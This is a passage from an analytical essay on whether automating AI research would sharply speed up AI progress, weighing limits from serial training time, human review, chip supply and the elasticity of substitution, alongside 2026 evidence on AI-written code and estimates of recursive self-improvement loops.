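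Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the point in more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The AI he describes runs in millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much additional intelligence helps when other things are scarce. Cells, animals and machines still work at their own speed. Some questions lack data, as in particle physics, where theorists must wait for accelerators to produce it. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. People add delays through laws, clinical trials and habits, and the laws of physics set limits that cannot be broken.

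Amodei thinks that intelligence gradually gets around many of these limits, for instance through laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. He estimates that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That is about ten times the normal pace, even with millions of copies at work, and it matches only the bottom of the range he gives for thinking speed. The estimate is a guess, but it comes from someone with good reason to expect a lot from AI.

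AI research involves less of this waiting than medicine because most of its experiments run on computers, but those experiments still take time. Trammell notes that a training run includes computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only something like faster chips can shorten each run. If a research cycle consisted of three months of thinking and three months of training, researchers who thought 50 times faster would finish it in a little over three months, slightly less than twice as fast. The speedup would be much larger if small experiments lasting a few hours could answer most of their questions.

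Greenblatt and Lifland explicitly set this problem aside. AutomatedCorp gets 50 years of thinking time, but its chips run no faster than NormalCorp's. Instead of running a training job for five years on 50,000 H100s, the company would have to do the same work in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million, if the job could be split across that many chips.

People can be the slowest part of the system. Steinhardt guessed that his 2030 model would work for the equivalent of several human days before it needed correction or a fresh start. If that means three eight-hour days, each copy would need attention about every five hours at five times human speed and every 12 minutes at 125 times. The total would still fall from about 375,000 checks an hour to 75,000 at the faster speed, because far fewer copies would be running. But if a supervisor takes ten minutes to respond, the slower copy loses the equivalent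 of 50 minutes of human work, and the faster one loses almost 21 hours.

### Whether experiments run out of chips

A laboratory with unlimited fast researchers still has a limited number of chips to test their ideas. In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI company uses only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers throughout 2027, because additional researchers would be idle for lack of experiments. The share of computing power it devotes to experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027.

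Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* summarises the dispute over whether a shortage of chips would limit faster AI research. About half of recent AI progress has come from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If algorithms improve ten times faster while the supply of chips stays fixed, overall progress is five times faster. Sceptics reply that finding better algorithms requires experiments, which need chips, so a shortage would slow that half too.

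How much it would do so depends on how well thinking can replace computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling. For a standard production function in which labour and computing power start with equal weight, a fixed supply of chips would have these effects:

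| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.75 | 4.5× | 8× |
| 0.9 | 7.5× | 512× |
| 1 | 10× | No limit |
| 2 | 30× | No limit |

The hundredfold increase in labour here could come from a hundredfold gain in speed, which has no parallelism penalty, but output would still rise at most tenfold unless σ is above 1. The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ just below 1, so a small error in measuring σ could change the predicted speed-up from modest to huge.

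Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour and computing can replace each other in AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on spending and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they used total research computing, the two appeared to be good substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of leading models, by counting how many near-frontier experiments a company had enough computing to run, the two appeared to be complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. Four companies provide too little data to decide between these results. Which one is right depends on whether experiments on small models show what will work on large ones.

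Replying to the bottleneck argument, also in 2025, Davidson questions whether economists' estimates from other industries apply. Those estimates come from modest changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, while automation would increase research labour many times over. With so much thinking available, researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, learn more from small models and find improvements that need few experiments. Better algorithms would also reduce the computation needed for an experiment of a given quality, so the same chips could run more of them.

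Davidson's last argument works for experiments at a fixed level of ability. Greenblatt and Lifland assume, for example, that AutomatedCorp could train a system as good as GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100s. The argument doesn't help if the useful experiments are always near the frontier, because the frontier moves too. Davidson's other arguments are plausible but mostly untested, since no laboratory has ever had a hundred times more good research labour than it could supply with chips.

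### Evidence from 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at AI companies to provide a partial test. Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges into its own software, but the company has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Amdahl's law predicts this if writing code is only part of the job. If coding once took 40% of researchers' time, for example, making it instant would speed up their work by at most a factor of 1.7. The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to time saved, because it includes code that someone then had to check, and some that nobody would have written otherwise.

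Studies by He and colleagues and by Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among programmers more widely, with coding activity growing faster than finished releases or human review. A programmer with a fast agent can produce far more changes in a day, but colleagues read them no faster than before, so the changes wait. More or faster agents would lengthen the queue unless reviewing speeds up too.

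This evidence counts against forecasts of large gains well before full automation, but it doesn't contradict the forecasts for full automation itself, in which AI would also take over reviewing and choosing experiments. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model in December 2025, its forecasters lowered their estimates of the speed-up from partial automation. One of them estimated that AI was then speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1.

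In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how close AI progress as a whole is to accelerating by itself. They represent this progress as a network of links, for example from better models to more research effort and from more effort to better models. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output for a 1% change in its input. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop shows how strongly the loop reinforces itself.

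If the product is 0.8, a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 8%, then 6.4%, and so on, for a total of about 50%. If the product is above 1, each round is larger than the last. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026 puts the loops below the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.
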